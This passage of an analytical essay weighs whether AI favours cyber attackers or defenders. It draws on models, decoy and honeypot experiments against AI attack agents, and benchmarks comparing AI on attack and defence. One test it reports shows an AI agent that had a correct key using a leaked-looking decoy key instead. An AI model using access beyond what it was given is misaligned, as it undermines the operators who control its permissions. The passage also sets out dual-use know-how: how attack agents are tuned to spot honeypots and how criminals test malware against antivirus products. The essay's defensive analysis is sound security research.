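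Vendors already sell this kind of testing. Help Net Security's *What breach and attack simulation needs to become in the AI era* (2026), an article sponsored by Picus and written by one of its engineers, promotes autonomous simulation as a way to find detection gaps and counter AI attacks. To test that claim, a company could count how many of the real intrusions it learns about from outside sources, such as the police or a ransom demand, had raised an alert. If planted attacks had suggested a recall of 80% but only 40% of those intrusions had raised an alert, the simulation would be missing something important. This comparison leaves out intrusions that nobody ever finds, but a vendor couldn't improve the result by changing its own tests.

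### When repairs last and when they don't

Planting attacks reduces misses only if someone fixes the gaps it reveals. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study whether a defender who keeps finding and fixing weaknesses will eventually run out of them. Their model is about attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, but the same mathematics applies to gaps in detection rules.

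Suppose there are N gaps. In every round of testing, each remaining gap has at least a probability ε of being found, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The defender fixes each gap before the next round and it stays fixed. A particular gap then survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that at least one gap survives can't be larger than the sum of these probabilities, so it is at most

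N(1 − ε)ᵗ

This shrinks towards zero, so the defender eventually closes every gap. With 1,000 gaps and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, there is at least a 95% chance that none is left after 194 rounds, or just under four years of weekly tests. Starting with 10,000 gaps adds only about 45 rounds. The chance of finding each gap matters much more. At 0.5% per round, reaching the same 95% chance takes nearly 2,000 rounds, or 38 years.

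Testing takes far fewer rounds when each fix covers many related attacks. Majumdar and Chavan consider tests that pick one attack at random each round. With 1,000 attacks and a separate fix for each, finding them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 50 families of 20 and one fix covers a whole family, it takes about 225. This supports CISA's advice to write rules about behaviour, since a rule that matches one exact command covers only one attack in the family.

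The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that every gap has a real chance of discovery. If a server doesn't record logins, tests that rely on login records have no chance of revealing an intruder there, however many rounds the defender runs. The defender would find fewer new gaps each month and might reasonably conclude that the work was nearly finished. A gap can also go undiscovered if the chance of finding it falls too quickly. If testers have a 10% chance of finding a gap in the first year and that chance halves every year afterward, the probability that they never find it is about 81%.

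The assumption that fixes last seems even more doubtful for detection rules, because analysts add exclusions, software updates change the format of records, and the company replaces its servers. Suppose each open gap has a 5% chance of being found and closed in each round of testing, and each closed gap has a 1% chance of reopening. The share of gaps that are open then settles at 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, where as many reopen as close. A company with 1,000 possible gaps would end up with about 167 open, no matter how long it kept testing.

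Companies can avoid losing an old fix unnoticed by keeping every planted attack that once got through and running it again after each change. Majumdar and Chavan propose a growing collection of these attacks, plus a set of harmless cases that the defence must let through, so that a defence can't pass by blocking everything. They built a small version in which a proof checker confirms that a filter blocks the attacks and allows the harmless cases. For detection rules, the harmless cases would be normal events that mustn't raise an alert. This method detects a lost fix only for the exact attacks in the collection.

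New attacks also keep appearing. If ten new gaps open every round and testers find 5% of the open ones, the number of open gaps settles at about 200. An attacker needs only one open gap, and Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender facing an endless supply of possible attacks can eventually fix each one and still have some unfixed at every moment.

The second half of the model treats the defender's choices as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The defender pays for faster discovery of weaknesses, faster repair after a break-in, or both. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend. If m is the rate at which the defender finds a weakness before an attack and μ is the rate at which it ends a break-in, the attacker gives up when

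m × μ ≥ vr / c

Here v is what the attacker gains per day inside, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds a weakness, and c is what that effort costs. If AI halves the attacker's costs, the defender has to double one of the two rates, or raise each by about 41%, to keep the attacker away. A defender who can't afford that may still benefit from ending break-ins sooner. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, paying for faster repair as well as discovery left the chance of a break-in at 58% but cut the attacker's expected time inside by more than half.

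The numbers in these examples are illustrative. The model includes a repair rate for the defender, μ, but doesn't represent how the defender learns of the break-in. A company that takes 122 days to discover a spy has a very low μ, even if its staff work quickly once they know. The model also assumes the attacker can see the defender's abilities before choosing how hard to try, which real attackers usually can't do.

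## What attackers cannot see

An intruder inside a company's network may not know whether anyone has noticed them, whether the files they are copying are real, or why a password that worked yesterday has stopped working. Security staff may have cancelled it, or its owner may have changed it. This uncertainty is the main objection to the premise that attackers can easily check whether their attempts worked.

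Defenders can deliberately add to an intruder's uncertainty. In silent detection, the defender notices an intruder but doesn't react in any way the intruder can see. Staff might watch for a few days to find every account the intruder controls, or quietly move the intruder to a copy of the system where they can do no harm.

Suppose a company notices 40% of intruders within a week. If it always removes them immediately, an intruder who still has access after a week can be sure that nobody has noticed. If it removes half of them and quietly watches the other half, 20% of all intruders are being watched and 60% are unnoticed. An intruder who still has access then has a 25% chance of being watched, and can't rule this out just because the access works, much as a defender can't rule out an intrusion just because a night passes without alerts.

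Watching an intruder instead of removing them is risky, because they may do damage before anyone steps in. It also fails if the intruder can see what the staff see, as the CISA red team could when it read the security staff's email.

### When a mistake ends the search

Heelan's QuickJS agents could fail any number of times because they worked on a private copy. Heelan therefore adds a third condition for attacks to depend mainly on computing power, that an agent can find the solution offline and then use it. If the agent has to search inside the real system, a wrong action may get it detected and removed, which ends the search permanently. Heelan thinks this risk applies to getting in with an exploit, moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data.

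Heelan concludes only that the QuickJS experiment is weaker evidence about these things, not that AI can't do them. As an early sign, Heelan suggests watching for companies that sell agents to run other firms' live computer systems without human help. In that work, too, some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the main database. In January 2026 Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated this work.

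A simple model gives a sense of how much expulsion matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s. After a failure, the defender expels the attacker with probability d, and otherwise the attacker tries again. If P is the chance of eventual success, then

P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P

because an attacker who fails and survives is back where they started. Solving for P gives

P = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

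An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt is certain to succeed eventually if nobody ever expels them. If 1% of failures lead to expulsion, the chance of eventual success falls to about 50%, and if 10% do, it falls to about 9%, however much computing power the attacker has.

These illustrative numbers come from a model in which attempts are independent, s and d never change, only failures get an attacker expelled, and expulsion is final. A real attacker may learn from failures, which raises s, and a defender who has seen something odd may watch more closely, which raises d. Expulsion often isn't final. An attacker with ten separate ways in, or ten similar companies to try, would have about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once even when d is 10%.

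The attacker in this model knows when the search is over. Suppose that instead of expelling a detected attacker, the defender moves them to a copy of the system where every attempt fails. With s at 1% and d at 10%, an attacker who has failed 20 times in a row has only about an 11% chance of still being on the real system. They can't tell this from the failures, so they may carry on for hundreds more attempts, while an expelled attacker would already be looking for another way in.

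### Detection speed and the number of defences

Most companies have several defences, and an attacker may have to get past all of them before anyone notices. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models this as a race. If the defender detects attackers at a rate λ, each defence takes time τ to get past, and there are n defences, the chance of getting through them all undetected is

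e^(−λτn)

If the defender takes as long on average to notice an attacker as the attacker takes to get past one defence, λτ is 1 and the chance of getting past ten defences is about 1 in 22,000. An attacker who works twice as fast halves λτ, which raises the chance to about 1 in 150. If AI makes both sides faster by the same factor, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but the attacker can make more attacks each year.

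Lohn also models attackers who learn, counting attempts instead of time. Each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the current defence, each failure has a 5% chance of revealing the attacker, and a defence stays beaten once the attacker gets past it. Lohn calculates that if 100,000 attackers each face 15 such defences, the chance that even one gets through undetected is below 5%.

That figure is much too low. Lohn's formula assumes every attacker has the average number of failures, which is 19 per defence, but among 100,000 attackers some will be very lucky. Each defence works like the expulsion model with s and d both at 5%, so an attacker gets past one undetected about 51% of the time and past all 15 about 0.0045% of the time. On average, four or five of the 100,000 would succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%.

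Lohn's broader point, that a few extra defences can offset a huge number of attackers, still holds. Seven more defences would bring the chance of a breach back below 5%. Keeping 15 defences and doubling the detection rate to 10% would bring it down to about 1%. But the defences have to fail independently, and each one may slow down the company's own staff. Defenders also have trouble knowing the detection rate, for the same reason they have trouble knowing their recall.

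### Fake systems, files and passwords

A decoy is a fake system, file or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so nearly any use of one is worth investigating. Security staff call a fake system a honeypot, and a fake password or key a honeytoken or canary. A decoy also misleads an attacker who checks whether the attack worked, because the login succeeds and the files arrive, but the files are worthless.

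The most thorough experiment on people is the Tularosa Study, in which professional penetration testers spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 machines. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses results from 123 of them. For 60 of these testers, the network also contained 50 decoys that answered scans like real machines but couldn't be exploited. The organisers warned some testers, including some who faced no decoys, of possible deception on the network.

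All 60 testers who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. A single packet sent to a decoy was enough to raise an alert, so anyone who scanned the whole network would set one off. But an intruder who already knew which machine they wanted might have avoided the decoys.

Testers who encountered decoys without a warning got about 3,000 failure messages from one well-known exploit, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other three groups. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these testers kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. Some testers who had a warning but no decoys suspected deception where there was none. One reported that the network "was filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on false leads. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys,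 and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

The warning didn't make testers avoid the decoys. Testers who were warned set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't, perhaps because the warned testers went looking for the deception. Testers faced no consequences if a defender caught them, so real intruders might be more careful. *The Moonraker Study*, an earlier controlled experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, also found that deception confused people and prevented them from completing a data theft.

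### AI agents that meet decoys

AI agents are harder to fool with simple decoys. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, had four models attack 15 web applications with known flaws, allowing three tries at each. Without defences, the agents succeeded in 29 of the 60 model-application pairs. The researchers then planted 13 fixed tricks from earlier work, including a 2025 system called CHeaT, and the agents still succeeded in 29. They ignored false clues that didn't fit what they were already investigating, and dropped others after one or two checks.

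AgentSnare instead builds its decoy during the attack. When the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent has already seen. Ordinary software then stores the file so that it looks the same if the agent checks it again. With AgentSnare running, the agents broke into none of the 60 real applications, although the agents could still reach them. The agents submitted 724 claims to have finished the job, 648 of which relied on evidence from the decoy.

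Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a defense closer to silent detection. Before an attack, a language model reads the application's source code, predicts where attackers will strike and plans decoys. During the attack, a router (software that decides where each request goes) watches for visitors who use a fake credential, open a decoy page or attack a predicted target. It then sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, with no visible sign of the switch.

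The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Artex, the attack software that criminals and spies were already using.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real system breached, no defence | Real system breached, with decoys and copy | Exploit worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| Artex | Same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Artex | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

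The Artex results are the fairer test because Roh and colleagues designed the decoys while observing Opus 4.8 on the first 40 tasks. But only 31 of Artex's 40 runs against the defence on those tasks were valid.

In 26 of its runs, Artex wrote an exploit that worked on a copy of the target instead of the real machine. Even a perfectly accurate test of whether an exploit works may not show an attacker whether the target is real. The router typically identified Artex after five or six requests, in under half a minute, so the copy received most of the attack.

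Artex's operators would also have received false reports. Roh and colleagues ran Artex on 120 tasks with decoys, half using a more elaborate version of the defence. Artex reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 tasks, and on 20 of those it had no working exploit. In five cases, the same report correctly labelled something else as a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, so this weakness varies a lot between attackers.

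The experiment doesn't show that silence protects the real system better than blocking. Roh and colleagues compared their defence only with no defence, and returning errors to the same visitors might have worked just as well. Unlike blocking, silence leaves attackers believing wrongly that they have succeeded. The router's task was also easy because each attacker kept the same identity throughout. The router would have treated an attacker who changed address as a new visitor. And if it misclassified a customer as an attacker, the customer would be stuck on the fake application. This never happened to the automated visitor the researchers used as a check, but that visitor only followed links and never logged in or searched.

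Decoys do nothing against an attacker who does not need to touch them. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) left a real key exposed on one page of a test system and placed decoys nearby. A small AI model ignored the decoys, found the key and took the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, which stole the records in all 20 sessions where the real key was exposed, but failed in all 20 where the key was missing and all 20 where a fake key had replaced it.

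Removing the key therefore accounted for all of the prevention. The fake key added detection, because the agent tried to use it in 19 of 20 sessions and revealed itself each time. A company should close any security hole it can, and leaving a decoy in the same place may also help it learn that someone tried to exploit the hole.

In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an AI agent with legitimate access had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key that looked leaked, and the system locked it out. This was a single case with a small model. Still, decoys produce few false alarms only because legitimate users leave them alone, and a company whose own agents explore its systems may not be able to rely on those agents to do so.

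Attackers can also train or instruct their agents to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent called Rouxii that correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed what to look for, and 19% without that list. Widely available honeypots have recognisable quirks that anyone can study. AgentSnare instead writes new material for each attacker, and when Wang and colleagues ran Rouxii against it, 78% of the agent's completion claims still rested on decoy evidence, compared with 97% for an unwarned agent using the same model, GPT-5.4. Rouxii broke into none of the 15 applications, but this is weak evidence that AgentSnare prevents break-ins, because Rouxii had broken into only three without any defence.

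Recognising decoys is useful only if the attacker doesn't also reject real systems. Suppose an agent correctly identifies 97% of decoys but mistakes 20% of real machines for decoys. It will avoid most traps, but it will also skip one in five real targets and never learn of these missed detections.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Decoys can also warn defenders who don't own them. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released urgent fixes for two flaws together called PHP2Shell. Website owners needed to know whether attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

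OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the company's decoy servers received a request resembling the exploit about 16 hours before the PHP2Shell fixes came out. Amazon found signs of attempts from 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Decoys receive so little traffic that defenders can keep all of it and search it again once they know what an attack looks like.

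It took longer to find out whether any attempt had worked. OffSeq's decoys only imitated a web server, so they could record attempts, but none could succeed. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report, as Greig (2026) notes in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. On 23 October, dozens of experts were still saying that no attempt had succeeded.

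A decoy that runs the vulnerable software can show whether an attack works. Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) reports that by 26 October, researcher Adel Karimi's decoys had captured a working attack. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a public log from a company that runs sensors across the internet, listed 209,276 attempts and two confirmed successes by 28 October. Those figures don't give a success rate, because GreyNoise could confirm a success only on sensors it had deliberately left vulnerable.

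Both successes came from one address, about an hour and a half apart. Each time, the attacker made the breached server contact the attacker's own machine, a check much like the one Heelan's software used. The check confirmed that the exploit had worked, but the server existed only to record attacks.

Decoys of this kind mostly reveal attackers who try every server they can find, and are much less likely to reveal someone who has picked a particular victim. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a claim by the security company Dream that a Chinese group used the flaws to breach servers affiliated with the US government. Dream's evidence was the attackers' own tools and logs, including a version of the exploit written for one make of firewall. An ordinary decoy web server would probably never have received that attack.

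### Paying to find out what defenders see

Attackers can privately test their tools against copies of defensive products and their commands against public detection rules. This moves part of the search offline, where failures have no consequences. In the expulsion model, if an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt could lower d from 10% to 1% this way, their chance of eventual success would rise from 9% to 50%.

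Criminals have paid for this feedback for years. On 27 May 2025, police in the United States, the Netherlands and Finland seized four websites that helped criminals disguise malicious software and test whether antivirus products would detect it. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes one of them, AVCheck, as among the largest testing services of its kind. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. Services like these cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests a customer wanted.

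The prices suggest that attackers don't get this information for free from their attacks. The prices are only a rough guide to its value, because some of the services also did the disguising. But the customers included serious criminals. The FBI linked one of the four sites to at least 37 other investigations and to the ransomware group Ryuk.

The customers' testing was also less private than they may have assumed. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025), says investigators made undercover purchases from the sites and used email addresses and other data to connect the sites to known ransomware groups. In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a man they suspect of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). An attacker who tests on their own equipment avoids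 this risk but must obtain the products and keep them updated.

Even a perfectly private test gives an attacker only limited information. According to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*, AVCheck's customers learned which antivirus products their software could get past. They didn't learn how it would fare against rules a particular company had written for itself, or whether an analyst there would later notice an odd login. An attacker also can't buy a copy of a company's decoys to practise on, unless the company uses the same ones as everybody else.

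## What the difference means for AI agents on each side

Attackers and defenders both miss some of their mistakes, but attackers can check more of their work quickly and reliably. The next step in the argument is that AI gains most where such checks exist, so automation helps attack more than defence. A few experiments now compare AI agents on both kinds of work.

### What a larger budget buys

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested the same models on attack and defence tasks and measured how much better they did when they could spend more. The attack tasks were 39 capture-the-flag challenges from the Cybench benchmark. The defence tasks came from Boss of the SOC, a public competition in which players search a fictional company's records to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware attack. The competition has 31 scored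 questions worth 10,300 points.

DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model that anyone can download, solved 76.1% of the attack challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10. On the defence questions, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that investigation doesn't improve with spending the way attack does, and depends more on choosing the right searches.

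The two comparisons aren't alike, though the pattern seems to fit the argument. The attack figures come from a single set of attempts, with the lower score calculated afterwards by counting any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The defence figures come from two separate sets of attempts, and the set with the higher limit cost less, $39.29 against $43.50. DeepSeek spent less than 50 cents per attempt on average in both sets. Raising a limit that an agent rarely reaches can't show how more spending would affect its results.

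Kassianik and colleagues also calculated four models' scores on both kinds of task with and without the $0.80 limit, which is a fairer comparison.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 limit | Attack, full limit | Defence, $0.80 limit | Defence, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
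| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

Opus gained much more on attack, while GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. DeepSeek v4 Pro's attack result isn't informative, because its full limit was only $0.75.

Much of the pattern reflects how much room each model had to improve. With the full limit, Opus solved about 42% of the attack challenges it would otherwise have failed and earned about 30% of the defence points it would otherwise have missed. For GPT-5.5, the figures are about 30% and 27%. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash shows a large gap, with 43% on attack and zero on defence.

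The defence budget also covered paid lookups. One purchase of a website's past ownership records cost $1.29, which alone exceeded the $0.80 limit, so some of the gains on defence may come from a single purchase rather than longer reasoning.

Feedback may still help explain DeepSeek v4 Flash's result. A flag has a recognisable format, so an agent can tell when it has found one and knows to keep looking until then. DeepSeek was still solving new attack challenges after more than 800 actions. But an investigator who finds a suspicious address in the records can't be sure it's the right one before submitting it. Kassianik and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: the extra searches often came after the agent had missed the key evidence.

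### A defence test that supplies feedback

The best models did about equally well on the two tests. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the attack challenges, and Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the defence points. This is evidence that AI agents aren't inherently bad at reading security records.

But the defence test gives the agent most of the information a real defender lacks. The agent learns from the questions that an intrusion happened and what to look for. For 23 of the 31 questions, it also receives answers to earlier ones. If it submits a wrong answer, it loses some points but learns that the answer was wrong and gets a hint. A company whose detector has missed an intrusion gets no such questions or hints. Both tests therefore measure work that can be checked, and neither shows how an agent performs without that check.

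The questions have also been public since 2017, so some models may have been trained on the answers. To test this, Kassianik and colleagues asked six models the questions without giving them records or tools. Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points, and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. GPT-5.6 Terra earned only 18.4% this way but 92.1% with the records, so it must have done most of the investigation itself.

Scores on this test can also vary a lot between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4% of the defence points in one run and 78.8% in a later one, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. That difference is larger than any effect of the budget on defence, and Kassianik and colleagues don't know its cause.

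### Hunting without a question to answer

Threat hunting is the search for intrusions that raised no alert. It is much closer to the problem of missed detections, because the hunter doesn't know what there is to find.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on this work. It mixed recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with the times and names changed, into databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows records. An agent had to search a database without hints and report the exact time of each malicious event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly reported 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No model found every malicious event in any run.

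To pass, a model needed a recall of at least 50% on every tactic (a broad stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing passwords). Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it on any.

The 3.8% probably understates how well the agent did. If the pass mark counts events in the same way, the five tactics on which Opus did well contain at most about 8% of the malicious events, so most of its misses must come from tactics that leave many records. A defender doesn't need to find every record of an intrusion, because one good lead is often enough to start an investigation. If an intrusion leaves 100 malicious records, an agent that finds 3.8% of them gives the analyst about four leads.

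Those leads help only if they aren't lost among false alarms, which recall doesn't measure. An agent that wrongly reported 0.1% of 100,000 harmless records would add 100 false leads to the four real ones. A hunting test should therefore give precision as much prominence as recall.

The answer key is also a problem because Chona and colleagues derived it from the public Sigma rules. An agent that noticed malicious activity those rules don't cover might get no credit, although finding such activity is the main purpose of hunting.

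A later round of the same test covered 11 models. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, each agent could make up to 50 searches per hunt, and none of the models passed. Opus 4.6 again did best, finding 4.49% of the events for $17.98 per run, while Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for 19 cents. Opus therefore found about three times as many events for about 95 times the money, but this comparison doesn't show what a larger budget would do for either model.

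Some agents stopped before using all their searches because they concluded that they had finished, which is the clearest sign in these experiments that missing feedback matters. An agent can tell that it hasn't solved a capture-the-flag challenge because it doesn't have the flag, but after finding three malicious events, it can't tell whether there are hundreds more.

Still, the hunting test doesn't show how much of the poor performance comes from missing feedback. The task is also long, the agents have few searches, and reporting exact times is fiddly. Researchers could isolate the effect of feedback by running the same hunts twice and telling the agent in only one version how many malicious events remained. Without such tests, the claim that AI gains most from checkable tasks is plausible but not well tested in security.

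A better-organised search may make up for some of the missing feedback. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) reports that models in a test did better when they followed a fixed sequence of steps than when they reasoned freely. Tsegai and colleagues' triage system, in which one agent challenges another's conclusions, also did better than simpler designs.

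The hunting benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI for security teams. Simbian's chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the benchmark's authors, and MSSP Alert's *new simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of ai models* quotes him as saying that defence is harder than offence. According to SecurityBrief US, the company claims 95% accuracy for its own system, which adds other software around the model. Accuracy isn't a very useful measure here, because at the imaginary company that gets 16 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, a system that closed every alert as false would be right 98.4% of the time.

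The models in the hunting test are also old as of December 2026. Newer models may do considerably better, but they would still have to decide when to stop looking.

### Agents that attack and defend at once

Most studies test attackers and defenders separately, which makes the scores hard to compare. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) instead had AI agents compete in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

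| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders look much better than attackers if patching one flaw counts as success. That advantage disappears if success also requires keeping services running, because 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw had some downtime. Agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

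Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the attackers' 28.3% success rate and either of the stricter measures of defence. They present this as evidence against an inherent advantage for attackers, but the evidence is weak because the sample is small. If defence means patching and staying online, the true difference could plausibly range from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The researchers also urge defenders to adopt the agent software, and some of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes it.

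The contest gave both sides feedback. An attacker that captured a flag knew it had succeeded. The platform kept checking whether each team's services were running, and awarded points for this twice during the match. The defenders also knew that their machine was vulnerable and that an attack was under way, while a real company's security staff usually know neither.

However, the uptime checks showed only whether a defender had broken something, not whether its machine was safe. Opponents got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched a flaw, and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing. Patching may have helped, because some break-ins on the patched machines may have come before the patch, and a machine with easily found flaws is easier both to patch and to attack. But a defender that had fixed one flaw couldn't conclude that it had kept the attacker out.

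### The case that AI favours attack

Balassone and colleagues were responding to Potter and colleagues, among others, who had argued that advanced AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. One reason is that an attacker needs only one working exploit. Attackers can also tolerate a high failure rate, because they can run an unreliable AI system again. Defenders have to put reliability first, and they take a long time to install fixes, especially in places such as hospitals.

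Only the point about running the system again depends on observability, because an attacker has to recognise which attempt worked. The others would hold even if both sides saw all their failures.

Besides the claim about clear signals of success, the NCSC's case includes Chismon's argument that defenders act on live systems, where a mistake can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Martin's examples are a patch that takes down staff's remote access and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. Attackers don't need permission to cause disruption, but Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which limits how fast defenders can use AI.

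In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC rates AI as "highly likely" to make hostile groups faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale. It doesn't expect AI to change their goals much.

Defenders can test software before release using the same checks as an attacker, as Mozilla did with Firefox. They can also partly check the results of testing a finished network, because each successful break-in shows them a specific problem to fix. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites a Stanford study in which an AI system outperformed most human professionals at some kinds of authorised break-in tests on real company networks.

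Defenders also own the records of what happens on their systems. The competition scores and Hugging Face's quick reconstruction of its break-in suggest that this is a real advantage once defenders know where to look, but the hunting results show that it is much smaller when they don't.

A defender can also remove a whole class of flaw, for example by rewriting a program in a language that prevents memory errors. Exploits that an attacker spent months collecting may then all stop working on the same day. This is probably the defender's strongest long-term response, but rewriting old software takes years, and attackers can still target the systems that nobody has rewritten yet.

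AI developers can also treat attackers and defenders differently. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack challenges, but refusals affected only 5 of its 93 attempts at the defence questions. Such restrictions may slow attackers who depend on the newest commercial models. They do little to stop attackers who use DeepSeek v4 Flash, which refused nothing and solved 86.4% of the same challenges.

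The balance of these arguments depends a lot on how much of each side's work is easy to check. Suppose attackers can easily check 80% of their work and defenders 50%, and AI makes the checkable part ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. Attackers then finish about 3.6 times faster and defenders about 1.8 times faster. If AI makes the checkable part a hundred times faster instead, these figures rise only to 4.8 and 2.0, because the remaining work takes up nearly all the time.

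The percentages are invented, but the example shows how defenders' choice of work affects the speed they gain. If they moved enough effort from detection to finding and fixing flaws that 80% of their work became checkable too, they would gain as much speed as the attackers. Their gain in security could be larger or smaller than their gain in speed, because one fix can stop thousands of attacks but has no effect until someone installs it.

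### Problems that better feedback wouldn't solve

If every defender received an accurate message within a minute of each missed detection, some of their problems would mostly disappear. The infrastructure operator that CISA's red team attacked for three months would have known on the first day. Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare break-in on 19 June. Teams would notice when an exclusion in a detection rule hid a real attack.

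Slow patching would still be a problem. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the findings Anthropic had reported to them. They already know about the rest, so telling them about more bugs wouldn't make their software safer any sooner.

Many organisations also run old systems because replacing them is expensive. A company may know that its servers are out of date and still not pay to replace them. The NCSC's November 2026 announcement *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses.

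Fear of outages is also a separate problem from missing feedback. When a bad patch takes down a hospital's booking system, everyone knows within minutes, but by then the harm has begun. Testing the patch on a realistic copy of the network would reveal the failure earlier, but few organisations can copy their whole network, and the copy won't have real patients trying to book appointments.

Missing feedback can still make these other problems worse. Suppose installing a patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000, and waiting a month has a 0.5% chance of allowing a break-in that costs $1 million. The expected cost is $1,000 for patching and $5,000 for waiting, so the company should patch. But if it discovers only one in ten break-ins, waiting will appear to cost $500 on average. A manager who learns from visible losses will delay the patch, and the decision will look correct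 because most break-ins go undiscovered.

The same goes for budgets. Like Anderson's intelligence chief, a board that hears about every outage but few intrusions has a reason to neglect defence. Better detection might lead it to increase the security budget, which would pay for even better detection. The defender's difficulties therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for missing feedback and lack of money.

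The distinction matters for the argument about AI because the remedies differ. Planted attacks and decoys give defenders more feedback. Faster patching requires more maintainers, automatic updates or AI that writes fixes people can trust. If slow patching is the main problem, AI could favour attackers even if defenders saw every intrusion.

### What to automate first

If AI does best with a reliable verifier, defenders should start with work that has one. The table compares six tasks by how a defender could check the result and what happens if the AI system gets it wrong.

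| Task | How to check the result | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a reported bug | Run the example and watch for the fault | Wastes computing time |
| Writing a patch | See whether the exploit now fails and the program's tests still pass | May leave the flaw open or break something after installation |
| Writing detection rules | Run them on planted attacks and ordinary records | Adds false alerts or misses variations |
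| Closing alerts | Have a person recheck a random sample | Hides an intrusion |
| Hunting for intrusions | Confirm what the agent finds, though nothing confirms an empty result | Leaves the intruder in place |
| Blocking traffic or isolating machines | See whether legitimate services still work | Causes an outage |

Finding, reproducing and patching bugs come first. Agents can do nearly all of this work on private copies, and there are good checks on the results. But a company that automates only the search will mostly get a longer list of unfixed bugs. It should automate reproduction and patching at least as quickly, since reports now pile up at those steps.

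A patch also needs a stricter check than an exploit does. If the agent blocks only the input in the bug report, the exploit fails and all the tests pass, but a slightly different input may still trigger the bug. The defender can improve the check by having a second agent attack a copy of the patched program. This takes only some computing time, and an attacker will probably try the same thing anyway.

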